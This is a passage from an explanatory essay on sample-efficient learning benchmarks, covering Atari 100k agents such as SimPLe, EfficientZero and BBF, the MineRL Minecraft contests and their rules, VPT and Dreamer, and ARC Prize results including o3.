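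*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes a version in which the agent sees the last four frames in grey at 84 by 84 pixels. Some other Atari tests randomly repeat the agent's previous action to stop it from memorizing a sequence of moves, but this version does not. Kaiser and colleagues included only games on which their own agent or an existing one beat random play within 100,000 steps.

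Scores in different games aren't comparable, so researchers convert them to human-normalized scores:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

Scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0 and a professional games tester gets 1. The tester also had about two hours of practice (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, *Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023). In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the tester. An agent that gets 16.1 points, halfway between them, scores 0.5.

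The mean and the median over the 26 games can give very different impressions. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human tester on both measures with so little play. Its mean normalized score was 1.94 and its median 1.09. Its 414 points in Breakout, a normalized score of 14.3, add 0.55 to the mean. The median lies midway between its scores in its 13th and 14th best games, Pong and Qbert. EfficientZero was below human level in the other 12. If its normalized score had been zero in all of them, the median would be the same and the mean would still be 1.85.

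### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

Kaiser and colleagues suspected that people learn Atari games quickly because they can predict what will happen next. Their agent, SimPLe, first plays at random for 6,400 steps. It uses the recording to train a world model with 74 million parameters, which predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action. Another network then practises inside the world model and plays 6,400 more steps of the real game to add to the recording. SimPLe runs this cycle of training, practice and play 15 times.

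Errors accumulate when the world model predicts from its own output, so a stretch of imagined play usually lasts only 50 steps and starts from a real screen. SimPLe trains on a total of 15.2 million imagined steps, about 150 for every real one.

Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a version of DQN with six published improvements. In more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as many. Learning a world model therefore seemed to save a great deal of data.

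The saving required a lot of computation. The world model took about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame, while the real game took 0.4. At the model's speed, the imagined steps alone would take more than five days.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, questioned whether the world model was responsible for the gain. Rainbow keeps a replay buffer, a store of past moves and their results, and learns from random samples of it. The researchers, from DeepMind, pointed out that this buffer already works like a perfect world model for every situation the agent has met. A learned model that only imagines what follows from those same situations should do no better, because its predictions contain errors. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that learning from uniformly replayed moves is stable, while learning from a model's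 predictions can make the estimates grow without limit.

Rainbow normally draws one batch of 32 stored moves for every four steps of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues drew one batch per step. They also started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and used 20 steps of real rewards instead of three before relying on the network's estimate of later rewards. This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps. After 100,000, its median was about 25% higher, and it outscored SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. It had replayed 3.2 million stored moves, about a fifth as many as SimPLe had simulated.

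Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, went further and made eight updates per step. The number of updates per step of real play is now called the replay ratio. Standard Rainbow has a ratio of 0.25, and Kielak estimated that SimPLe's imagined practice was equivalent to a ratio of 31.5. With batches of 32, the agent learns from each stored move about eight times at a ratio of 0.25 and about 256 times at a ratio of 8. Raising the ratio is much like training a language model for more epochs.

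SimPLe and Kielak's Rainbow each outscored the other on 13 games. Rainbow's median score was 20.4% of human level, compared with 10.2% for SimPLe. A Rainbow run finished within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe's reported run time was more than three weeks.

In the original comparison, SimPLe therefore differed from Rainbow in two ways. It had a world model, and it also did far more learning per real step. Kaiser and colleagues had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but for runs of a million steps. Extra updates explain only part of the correction, since van Hasselt and colleagues also changed other settings. In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues accepted that the methods performed equally well, with 13 wins each, and noted that van Hasselt and colleagues had used SimPLe's earlier, weaker results.

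The ranking also depends on whether scores are summarized by mean or median. In Ye and colleagues' table, SimPLe has the higher mean (0.44 against 0.26), but Kielak's Rainbow has the higher median (0.20 against 0.14). Human reference scores vary between papers too, so SimPLe's 7.8 points in Boxing count as 188% of human level in Kielak's analysis but 64% with the reference scores in the 2026 paper on Pong.

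### How many runs a ranking needs

An agent's score also depends on luck, because its early random moves determine what it learns from. Most papers on Atari 100k had reported averages over three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five well-known agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from these results to see how much a published score might have differed by chance.

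"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" found that a reliable median score takes 50 to 100 runs. Two sets of 100 runs of the same agent could still differ by 20%. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the agent SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over one of its rivals.

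Two of the five agents were the retuned Rainbows. Kielak's version had the higher published median, but the 100 runs suggested that van Hasselt's might be better. An agent called CURL had looked better than van Hasselt's Rainbow partly because its developers had scored it by its best results instead of its final ones. When Agarwal and colleagues scored that Rainbow the same way, it came out far above CURL.

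Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs per game, that leaves 65 of 130 scores. Very high scores on one game cannot dominate the IQM, and it varies less by chance than the median. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended confidence intervals and charts of the full distribution of scores, which papers such as *From Observations to Events* (2026) now include.

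The IQM also has a weakness. If an agent fails in six of the 26 games, the IQM doesn't show whether it nearly succeeded in them or learned nothing.

### EfficientZero: planning with a learned model

Van Hasselt and colleagues had suggested that a learned model would be more useful for looking ahead before a move than for generating practice. EfficientZero looks ahead in this way, building on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game. The model predicts a compact internal summary of the next screen instead of its pixels. Before each move, EfficientZero tries 50 simulated moves in the model and explores the most promising sequences more deeply.

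Ye and colleagues found three faults in MuZero that hurt when data is scarce, and corrected them:

- MuZero's model learned only from rewards and from estimates of how well the game was going, which say little about what happens on the screen. EfficientZero also trains the model to make its predicted summary match the summary of the real next screen.
- It is hard to predict exactly when a player in Pong will lose a point, but easy to see that a player who doesn't move will soon lose one. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over the next few moves, not the reward at each.
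- Old stored moves come from an earlier and weaker version of the agent, so the rewards that followed them are a poor guide to what it could now achieve. EfficientZero relies less on the recorded rewards from older games and uses a new search with its current network to estimate the rest.

Without the first change, the mean fell from 1.94 to 0.88, and without either of the others it fell to about 1.5. MuZero scored 0.56 with the same settings. These comparisons are better evidence for a method than SimPLe's win over Rainbow, because the versions trained for the same number of steps.

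EfficientZero's mean and median scores were close to those that DQN reached with 500 times as many frames. That ratio is a generous measure of EfficientZero's data efficiency, because DQN made only one update for every four steps and was not designed to save data.

Ye and colleagues kept the network small. They cut the part that predicts the next state from 16 blocks of layers to one, and found that this did not hurt performance with so little data. Training still takes a lot of computation. It runs 120,000 updates on batches of 256 positions, so the agent uses each real step about 300 times. For 99% of the positions it trains on, the agent runs a new search for better moves. At 50 simulated moves per search, that is at least 1.5 billion simulated moves per game, or 15,000 for every real one.

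### BBF: a larger network without a world model

Schwarzer and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Montreal institute Mila, wanted to know whether a model-free agent could reach human level on the same budget. Their agent, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), has a network of 15 layers, each four times the usual width. DQN's network had three image-processing layers. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, put BBF's size at about 39 million parameters.

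Larger networks had usually failed to help model-free agents when data was scarce, and a high replay ratio made matters worse, because networks overfit to their early experience and then struggle to learn from later play. To counter this, BBF partly resets its network after every 40,000 updates, replacing the weights in the final layers with random values and moving those in the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps its stored moves, so the network can relearn the game from a larger and better record of play. At a replay ratio of 8, an agent makes 800,000 updates per game and goes through about 20 resets.

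BBF also uses weight decay, which helped more at higher replay ratios. After each reset, it counts ten steps of real rewards before relying on its own estimates, which speeds up learning. It then gradually reduces the ten steps to three, which makes the result more accurate. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the number of updates and the resets.

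BBF's IQM was above 1.0, about twice that of the agent it was built on, with nearly the same computation. A run took about six hours on one GPU. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero took at least four times as long to reach a similar score, which implies a day or more per run. Even at BBF's speed, 100 runs on each of the 26 games would take about 15,600 GPU-hours.

Larger networks helped only in combination with the other changes. The agent that BBF builds on did best at one or two times the usual width and worse beyond that, while BBF kept improving up to four times. Entrants in NanoGPT Slowrun likewise found that a larger text model did better only after they added strong regularization.

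### Later results and the games that still fail

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended EfficientZero to tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, and changed the search to sample possible actions and concentrate its simulations on the best of them. According to Knoche, it reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, up from EfficientZero's 1.94 and 1.09. These means and medians can't be compared directly with BBF's IQM.

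Two methods from 2026 did not reach these levels. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 0.93 for its model-free agent, compared with 0.54 for an improved Rainbow and 1.25 for DreamerV3, which practises inside a learned world model.

In November, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks and averaged their value estimates. They ran everything at a replay ratio of 2 to save computation. The ensemble's IQM was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF. A single network with 210 million parameters, about the ensemble's size, scored 0.72. The ensemble took 8 times as many GPU-hours as one BBF, and the large single network took 14 times as many. In the experiments on text, too, an ensemble beat one larger model trained on the same tokens. The ensemble's gain over a single BBF is much smaller when measured by the mean over all games, which, calculated from their per-game results, is 2.00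 for the ensemble and 1.97 for the single BBF. The single BBF did much better than the ensemble in Breakout.

In some games every one of these agents remains far below the tester. This table gives human-normalized scores as percentages, with the two BBF columns from the runs by Feigenbaum and colleagues:

| Game | EfficientZero | BBF | Ensemble of five BBFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
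| Seaquest | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Amidar | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Alien | 8% | 13% | 15% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| Hero | 28% | 22% | 15% |

The agents failed most clearly on Private Eye, where no agent in the table averaged even 100 points and the tester scored almost 70,000. The player is a detective who drives through many connected scenes, and Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe's world model could not handle the sudden jumps between them. Rewards are also rare, so an agent that starts by moving at random hardly ever receives one to learn from.

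Something similar happened to SimPLe in its bad runs of Freeway. A chicken that moves at random almost never gets across the road. If the agent settled on a strategy too early, its world model had been trained on too little of the road to be useful. In one run, the chicken learned to walk to the second lane and wait there until a car hit it.

Knoche's explanation is that people already know what is worth exploring, while these agents have to learn it. One remedy is to give agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57, a program that used such rewards, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the full Atari collection, but it practiced for far more than 100,000 steps.

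Different methods also do badly in different games. EfficientZero reached 306% of human level in Asterix, where Feigenbaum and colleagues got 34% with BBF. In Frostbite, EfficientZero scored 5% and BBF scored 55%. An agent that matches the human tester on average may therefore play a particular game very badly.

### Whether imagined practice counts

Ye et al. and Schwarzer et al. treat real interaction as the scarce resource. A robot wears out, and a medical treatment can harm a patient, so an agent that gets more from each trial is valuable even if it needs a day of computation afterwards. Van Hasselt et al. use "learning" for improvement from new experience and "planning" for improvement from more computation without new experience. Replay and imagined practice are both planning, and neither counts toward the benchmark's two-hour limit.

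Byrnes would count imagined practice along with real play when comparing machines with people, as with AlphaZero's 40 million games. On Atari, SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined steps correspond to about 280 hours of play. Van Hasselt's Rainbow replayed about 59 hours' worth of moves, and EfficientZero trained on about 570 hours' worth, not counting its searches. The human tester had two hours to practise and think.

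One reader asked Byrnes whether people might also run mental simulations, mostly unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes replied that he didn't find this plausible. Knoche, however, thinks the brain probably does learn a world model and use it to plan. If the brain rehearses at that speed, the 280 hours would be more comparable to two hours of human practice. The Atari results can't show whether it does, because they measure only what the agents do.

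The benchmark's history supports part of each position. Rainbow caught up with SimPLe largely by training more often on the same recorded play, which gives little evidence of how people learn from two hours of play. EfficientZero improved on MuZero by learning more from the same number of updates, which is closer to what both sides mean by a better learner.

Saving real play is an odd goal in Atari, since the real game runs about 80 times faster than SimPLe's world model. The games stand in for tasks where the real thing is slower than the model. Much of the reinforcement learning that companies do on language models does not involve such tasks. Another reader pointed out that actually running a program or shell command is often cheaper and more accurate than having a model imagine the result. Knoche gives the same reason why AI companies have so far done little practice inside learned world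 models. The argument for such practice is stronger when each real attempt takes a long time, as with a large training run.

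## MineRL: limits on both practice and computation

Atari 100k limits how much an agent can play but not how much it can compute. MineRL, a contest held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, 2020 and 2021, limited both. Entrants wrote programs that trained an agent to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Each program could use 8 million steps of live play, a large set of recordings of people playing, and four to six days on one specified machine.

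Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, gave two reasons for the limits. The first was that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning had needed so much practice that few laboratories could afford to repeat them. OpenAI's program, for example, had played the equivalent of more than 11,000 years of the strategy game Dota 2. The second was that robots and self-driving cars can't practise on that scale.

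### The way to a diamond

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated world made of blocks. The player starts with nothing and has to make a series of tools to mine diamonds. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, which is used to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace turns into iron for an iron pickaxe. Of the three pickaxes, only the iron one can mine diamonds, which are also two to ten times rarer than other ores.

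MineRL agents see a small picture of the world and a list of what they carry, and they act 20 times a second. An attempt, or episode, ends when the agent dies, finds a diamond or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes. An agent that acts at random has practically no chance of a diamond, so the organisers also gave points for the first time an agent obtained each item on the way:

| Stage | Points for each item | Total |
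|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe | 19 |
| Stone | 16 for a block of stone, 32 each for a furnace and a stone pickaxe | 80 |
| Iron | 64 for ore, 128 for an ingot, 256 for an iron pickaxe | 448 |
| Diamond | 1,024 for the first diamond | 1,024 |

A perfect episode is worth 1,571 points, and everything except the diamond adds up to 547.

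Even with these points, the agent rarely gets to practise the important moves. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) use the wooden pickaxe as an example in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*. To make one, the agent has to make a crafting table, put it down, look at it and choose one particular crafting action, and it needs to do this only once per episode. Eight million steps make about 440 full episodes, so an agent gets only a few hundred chances to learn it. A programmer could write this as a single if-then rule. Chopping wood is hard to write as a rule because the agent has to find and reach a tree, but it can practise this many times in one episode.

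The recordings were meant to help with this. They contain over 60 million frames, or about 830 hours, each paired with the player's actions, from players who agreed to have their games recorded on a public server. In an early test on chopping wood, people scored 64 and an agent that only copied the recordings scored 43.9. DQN, which learned only from its own play, scored 3.7, and random play scored 3.8.

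### The rules and the loopholes they closed

In most contests of this kind, teams submit a trained agent, so a team with more hardware can train for longer. MineRL's finalists submitted only their training code, and the organisers ran it from random starting parameters. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes several rules that protected this step. The organisers deleted every file larger than 4 megabytes, in case a team had hidden a trained network in its code. If an agent acted only on every fourth frame, the frames it skipped still counted towards the 8 million-frame limit.

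Retraining alone doesn't stop a team from writing its knowledge of Minecraft into the code, for example by telling the agent to walk towards anything that looks like bark. So the organisers replaced the game's textures (surface patterns) for the final round with ones no team had seen. They also changed the set of actions. These changes only partly worked. All nine top teams in 2019 had trimmed the list of actions, for instance by removing those that expert players almost never used, and some had written short fixed routines.

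The 2020 competition banned any hand-written choice of actions (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*). An agent could learn when to switch between skills, but its programmer could not write a rule making it switch once it was carrying a certain item. The competition also forbade extra rewards for approaching trees but allowed them for reaching unfamiliar situations.

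To enforce this, the organisers used a neural network to encode each action, such as "craft a table", as 64 numbers with no readable meaning. The network encoded the list of items the agent carried in the same way. A second network translated the agent's choices back into moves. The organisers changed all the encodings before the final round, so a rule written for the old ones would fail.

Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that the disguise completely stopped teams from designing actions by hand. Many teams switched to a general method, sorting the recorded human actions into 100 or more clusters and letting the agent choose among the cluster averages. Using too few clusters merged rare but essential actions, such as crafting, with others.

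The safeguards did not remove all prior knowledge. Teams knew that the game was Minecraft, so they could choose methods that suit a long chain of sub-goals. The rules also allowed public pre-trained networks that had not been trained on Minecraft. In 2021 the third-place team started from GPT-2 and found that it learned faster and scored higher than a similar network with random starting parameters. GPT-2's training text did not count towards any limit.

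### Three years without a diamond

No entry trained under the limits ever obtained a diamond:

| Year | Machine and time | Teams | Best score | Best score from recordings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Azure NC6 or NC12 cloud machine, 6 days | 47 | 61.61 | 42.41 |
| 2020 | One Nvidia P100, 4 days | 95 | 39.55 | 13.29 |
| 2021 | One Nvidia K80, 4 days | 59 | 76.97 | 22.97 |

An agent that always collected every item up to the furnace, and nothing more, would score 67. The best entries therefore got about that far on average, although the 2019 winner came within an item or two of a diamond in its best episode.

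The 2020 figure is a correction, because the organisers later disqualified the original winner, which had scored 72.51, for breaking the rules. Retraining, disguised actions and a code review had not revealed the violation before the results were published.

The average score fell from 25.8 points among the nine best finalists in 2019 to about 8 in 2020, excluding the disqualified team. The disguise probably explains much of the drop, but training time also fell from six days to four, and teams made fewer submissions during the pandemic.

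The three winners all split the task into stages, trained a separate skill for each and used the recordings heavily. The 2019 winner, CDS, kept the recordings in a separate replay buffer and adjusted how often its agent learned from them. HelloWorld, which placed first in 2020 after the disqualification, tried several learning algorithms for each stage and kept the best. X3, the 2021 winner, also had its agent imitate its own most successful episodes.

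Seven of the top nine teams in 2019 used the recordings, and the two that didn't came eighth and ninth, with about 8 points each. The team in second place that year used none of its 8 million practice steps and learned only by copying people. Live practice did help, since the best overall score was 1.5 times the best score from recordings alone in 2019, and about three times in 2020 and 2021. These ratios compare different teams, so part of the difference may come from skill. Luck also played a part, because each team's final score was the best of several submissions.

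In 2021 the organisers added an introductory track with no limits on practice, hardware or hand-written rules. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes and scored 645.55. Its agent chose among 20 actions that the team had designed. It practised for 2.5 billion frames, which is about four years of play and more than 300 times the main track's limit. X3 came second, finding a diamond in 10% of its episodes with a mostly hand-written program that learned only to chop trees.

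Both teams also entered the main track, where WinOrGoHome scored 22.97 and X3 scored 76.97. The introductory track lifted all the restrictions at once, so these results don't separate the value of extra practice from that of hand-written knowledge. X3's program suggests that hand-written knowledge alone can improve scores a lot.

### VPT: eight years of video

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) addressed the lack of practice differently, by collecting far more examples of people playing. The web has a vast amount of Minecraft video, but a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed. So they paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to work out each action from the frames before and after it. The network got 90.6% of key presses right.

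The researchers used one network to label the players' actions in about 70,000 hours (eight years) of web video. A second network then learned to predict a player's next action from the earlier frames alone. Labelling is easier than predicting because the labelling network also uses later frames. The researchers estimated that 100 hours of paid play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train it.

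The second network could chop trees and sometimes make a crafting table, but got no further. Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of the early game, then let it practise for 16.8 billion frames, about 27 years of play, with rewards for each item up to a diamond pickaxe. During practice, they penalised it for behaving too differently from how it had learned to play from the videos. Without the penalty, it forgot skills before they became useful and never got beyond a crafting table.

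The finished agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes. Skilled players with the same goal and time limit found them in 15%. The agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for people. An agent that started from random parameters earned almost no reward.

That failure is partly due to the controls. VPT plays with a mouse and keyboard as people do, and to get one log it has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. A random agent that attacks half the time would succeed about once in 10^18 tries, even if it were already facing a tree. MineRL simplified crafting to a single action, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

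### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4: practice inside a world model

DreamerV3 needed no human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, later published in *Nature*) describes how it practised inside its learned world model for 16 imagined steps at a time. After 100 million steps, or 58 days, of real play, every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft had found a diamond. Several strong rival algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Each DreamerV3 run took nine days on a single Nvidia A100.

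Hafner and his co-workers used the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks and did not tune them for Minecraft, so little hidden search for good settings went into the result. But the task was easier than MineRL's in two ways. Blocks took less effort to break, a change made because an agent that picks its actions partly at random can rarely hold a button down for long. Episodes also lasted 30 minutes instead of 15, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Every agent found a diamond at least once during training, which is a weaker result than VPT's rate per episode.

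Dreamer 4, at the opposite extreme, learned without any live play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a large world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play. They then taught the agent to copy the recorded actions, and finally let it improve by trial and error inside the world model, starting each imagined stretch from a recorded situation. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without live play, in a version of the task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers see this approach as a template for robotics, where practice with a partly trained robot can be dangerous.

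According to its paper, Dreamer 4 did better than the version of VPT that had no live practice, with 100 times less data. That ratio fits the 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI first collected. Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less than the 70,000 hours left after filtering.

MineRL had also tested learning without live play, in a separate track in 2020 where the best score was 13.29. Dreamer 4 had about three times as many hours of recordings as those entrants, but it also had hundreds of specialised chips instead of one graphics processor:

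| System | Human play | Live steps | Hardware | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL main track, 2021 | about 830 hours | 8 million | one K80, 4 days | none |
| WinOrGoHome, introductory track | none, but hand-designed actions and rewards | 2.5 billion | no limit | 21% of 15-minute episodes |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours with recorded keys | 16.8 billion | up to 720 V100s for 9 days, then 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for 6 days | almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
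| DreamerV3 | none | 100 million | one A100, 9 days | every trained agent found at least one |
| Dreamer 4 | about 2,500 hours | none | 256 to 1,024 TPU v5p chips | found some |

The 720 V100s trained the largest VPT model. The agent that found diamonds came from a model that was half that size and trained for half as many epochs, so it needed less computation.

### What the limits revealed and what they cost

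The large projects show that a machine can learn to find diamonds, but they offer little guidance on which methods a small project should use. MineRL gave dozens of teams the same data and machine, and its results clearly showed the value of human recordings and of separate skills for each stage. It also tested whether a training program works when someone else runs it. Baker and colleagues could do only one training run for each main result, so nobody knows how much those results would vary between runs.

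The limit on computation also ruled out some ways of using more computation to make up for limited practice. Four days for 8 million steps leaves 43 milliseconds per step, including the time to run the game. At the speed of BBF, the model-free Atari agent, 8 million steps would take 20 days. MineRL entrants could not raise the replay ratio nearly as far as Atari 100k entrants can, so a higher score was less likely to come only from training repeatedly on the same data.

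But neither limit covered development, so a team could practise and tune at home for as long as it liked, provided that its final run fitted the budget. This was expensive because one copy of MineRL's version of Minecraft runs at no more than 300 steps a second, so 8 million steps take more than seven hours. The organisers gave each 2019 finalist $1,500 in cloud credit to narrow the gap between rich and poor teams.

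The restrictions also discouraged participation. The number of individual participants fell from 1,115 in 2019 to 707 in 2020 and 468 in 2021. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that only people already skilled in reinforcement learning could take part in the main track, so they added the introductory track. They also thought 8 million steps might be too few for high performance on a task whose key events happen once per episode.

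MineRL's limits ruled out methods that work only at scale. In OpenAI's experiments, models that learned only by imitating human players made no crafting tables until they had more than 5,000 hours of recorded play, six times what MineRL provided. Those models had to craft with a mouse, so the threshold in MineRL may be lower, but a team that tried the approach under the contest's rules would probably have dropped it.

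DreamerV3 came closest to the contest's conditions, but it used 12.5 times as many steps as MineRL allowed and about twice as many days on a much faster chip. On other tasks, Hafner and his co-workers found that larger versions needed less play, as did versions that made more updates per step. A version that finds diamonds within 8 million steps may therefore be possible, but it would need more computation per step, which the contest also limited. MineRL scored every method at a single point on its learning curve, so a low score couldn't distinguish a method that would find diamonds after 100 million steps from one that never would.

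## ARC Prize: a few examples per puzzle and a limited computer budget

MineRL's organisers disguised the game because teams could otherwise write their own knowledge of Minecraft into an agent that had learned little. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had described this problem in general terms in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a test score measures only skill, which developers can raise almost without limit by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

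In Chollet's formula, skill on a task counts for more if the task is very different from anything the system knows, and for less if the system started with more knowledge or needed more practice. The formula measures all of these by the lengths of computer programs, as Solomonoff's theory does, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It leaves out computation, although Chollet mentioned that one could also count computation, time and energy.

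He also published a practical test, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). The puzzles require only core knowledge, psychologists' term for ideas that children have by about age four, such as that objects stay in one piece and that a closed shape has an inside. They require no language or facts about the world. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so solving one should help little with the next.

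### Three examples and one new case

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. Each pair has an input and the correct output. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right.

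In one of the public puzzles, each input is a black grid with green lines on it, and the output is the same grid with the black cells that green completely surrounds turned yellow. A line with a gap encloses nothing, but a small diamond of green cells that touch only at their corners counts as closed. Most people see the rule within seconds. A program with no concept of "inside" has to consider many other rules, such as ones based on the number of green cells or a black cell's distance from the edge.

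Three input-output pairs provide far more information than three examples of the switch puzzle, which gave one bit each. An output grid of ten by ten cells can hold up to 332 bits. Most cells repeat the input, so the actual amount is much smaller, but it is usually enough to rule out the wrong rules if the solver thinks of the right one. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the original set scored 97% and 98%.

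### The two settings

In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which tests systems in two settings. One is an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Entrants upload a program, which runs without internet access, so it can't use ChatGPT or Claude. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that in 2026 an entry could use four Nvidia L4 GPUs for 12 hours on the grid puzzles, and one RTX PRO 6000 GPU for nine hours on the newer interactive games. Prizewinners must publish their code.

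The other setting is a public leaderboard for commercial models, which plots each system's score against its cost per puzzle. Companies can spend far more there than in the contest. The stated limit is $10,000 for a whole test, but ARC Prize has since published runs on the interactive games that cost up to five times that amount.

The contest and the tests of commercial models both use hidden puzzles. The contest's final ranking uses a private set that never leaves ARC Prize's control. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because it has to be sent to the companies' servers.

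Neither the contest nor the leaderboard limits what a system learned beforehand. A contest entry can start from a network that a large company trained on trillions of words, and the leaderboard counts only the cost of running the test. The pseudonymous developer mvakde objects in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that this puts systems with huge training costs on the same chart as small ones trained only on the puzzles.

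### What o3 bought with more computation

For several years, the best programs searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" and "fill". This approach won the first Kaggle contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%. In 2024, test-time training on each puzzle's example pairs raised the contest's best score to 53.5%.

In December 2024 ARC Prize reported results for o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles with two levels of computation:

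| | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower setting | 6 | 330,000 | 75.7% |
| Higher setting | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much computation and halved the number of errors. ARC Prize first estimated that the lower setting cost $20 per puzzle, which put the higher one at about $3,400, but later raised its estimate for the lower setting to $200. Both runs used the same model and the same example pairs, so the extra 11.8 points came from computation alone. The model had trained on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed.

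*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by more than a factor of 1,000.

### The 2025 contest

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the grid format, but its puzzles combine several rules. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original set. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

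The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. A team from Nvidia, NVARC, won with 24.03%, ahead of 16.53% for the runner-up. Its network had 4 billion parameters and trained on a large number of artificial puzzles before it did test-time training on the hidden ones. By the end of the year, commercial systems had better scores at higher prices:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
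| NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a program by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq's program checks the model's solutions and has it improve them in a loop. With it, the same model scored 23 points higher, at 38 times the price. The contest winner's score comes from the private set and the others from the semi-private set, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The computation used on a single puzzle can also vary greatly. In an extreme example from Chollet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved a puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

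### Networks that train only on the puzzles

Some researchers tried to solve ARC without pre-training. In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that scored about 40% on the public test puzzles of the original set. One part of the network updates its state quickly and the other slowly, and the model revises its answer by passing it through the network repeatedly. It scored 32% when ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles. Most of the gain came from the repeated revision, and the two-part design made little difference.

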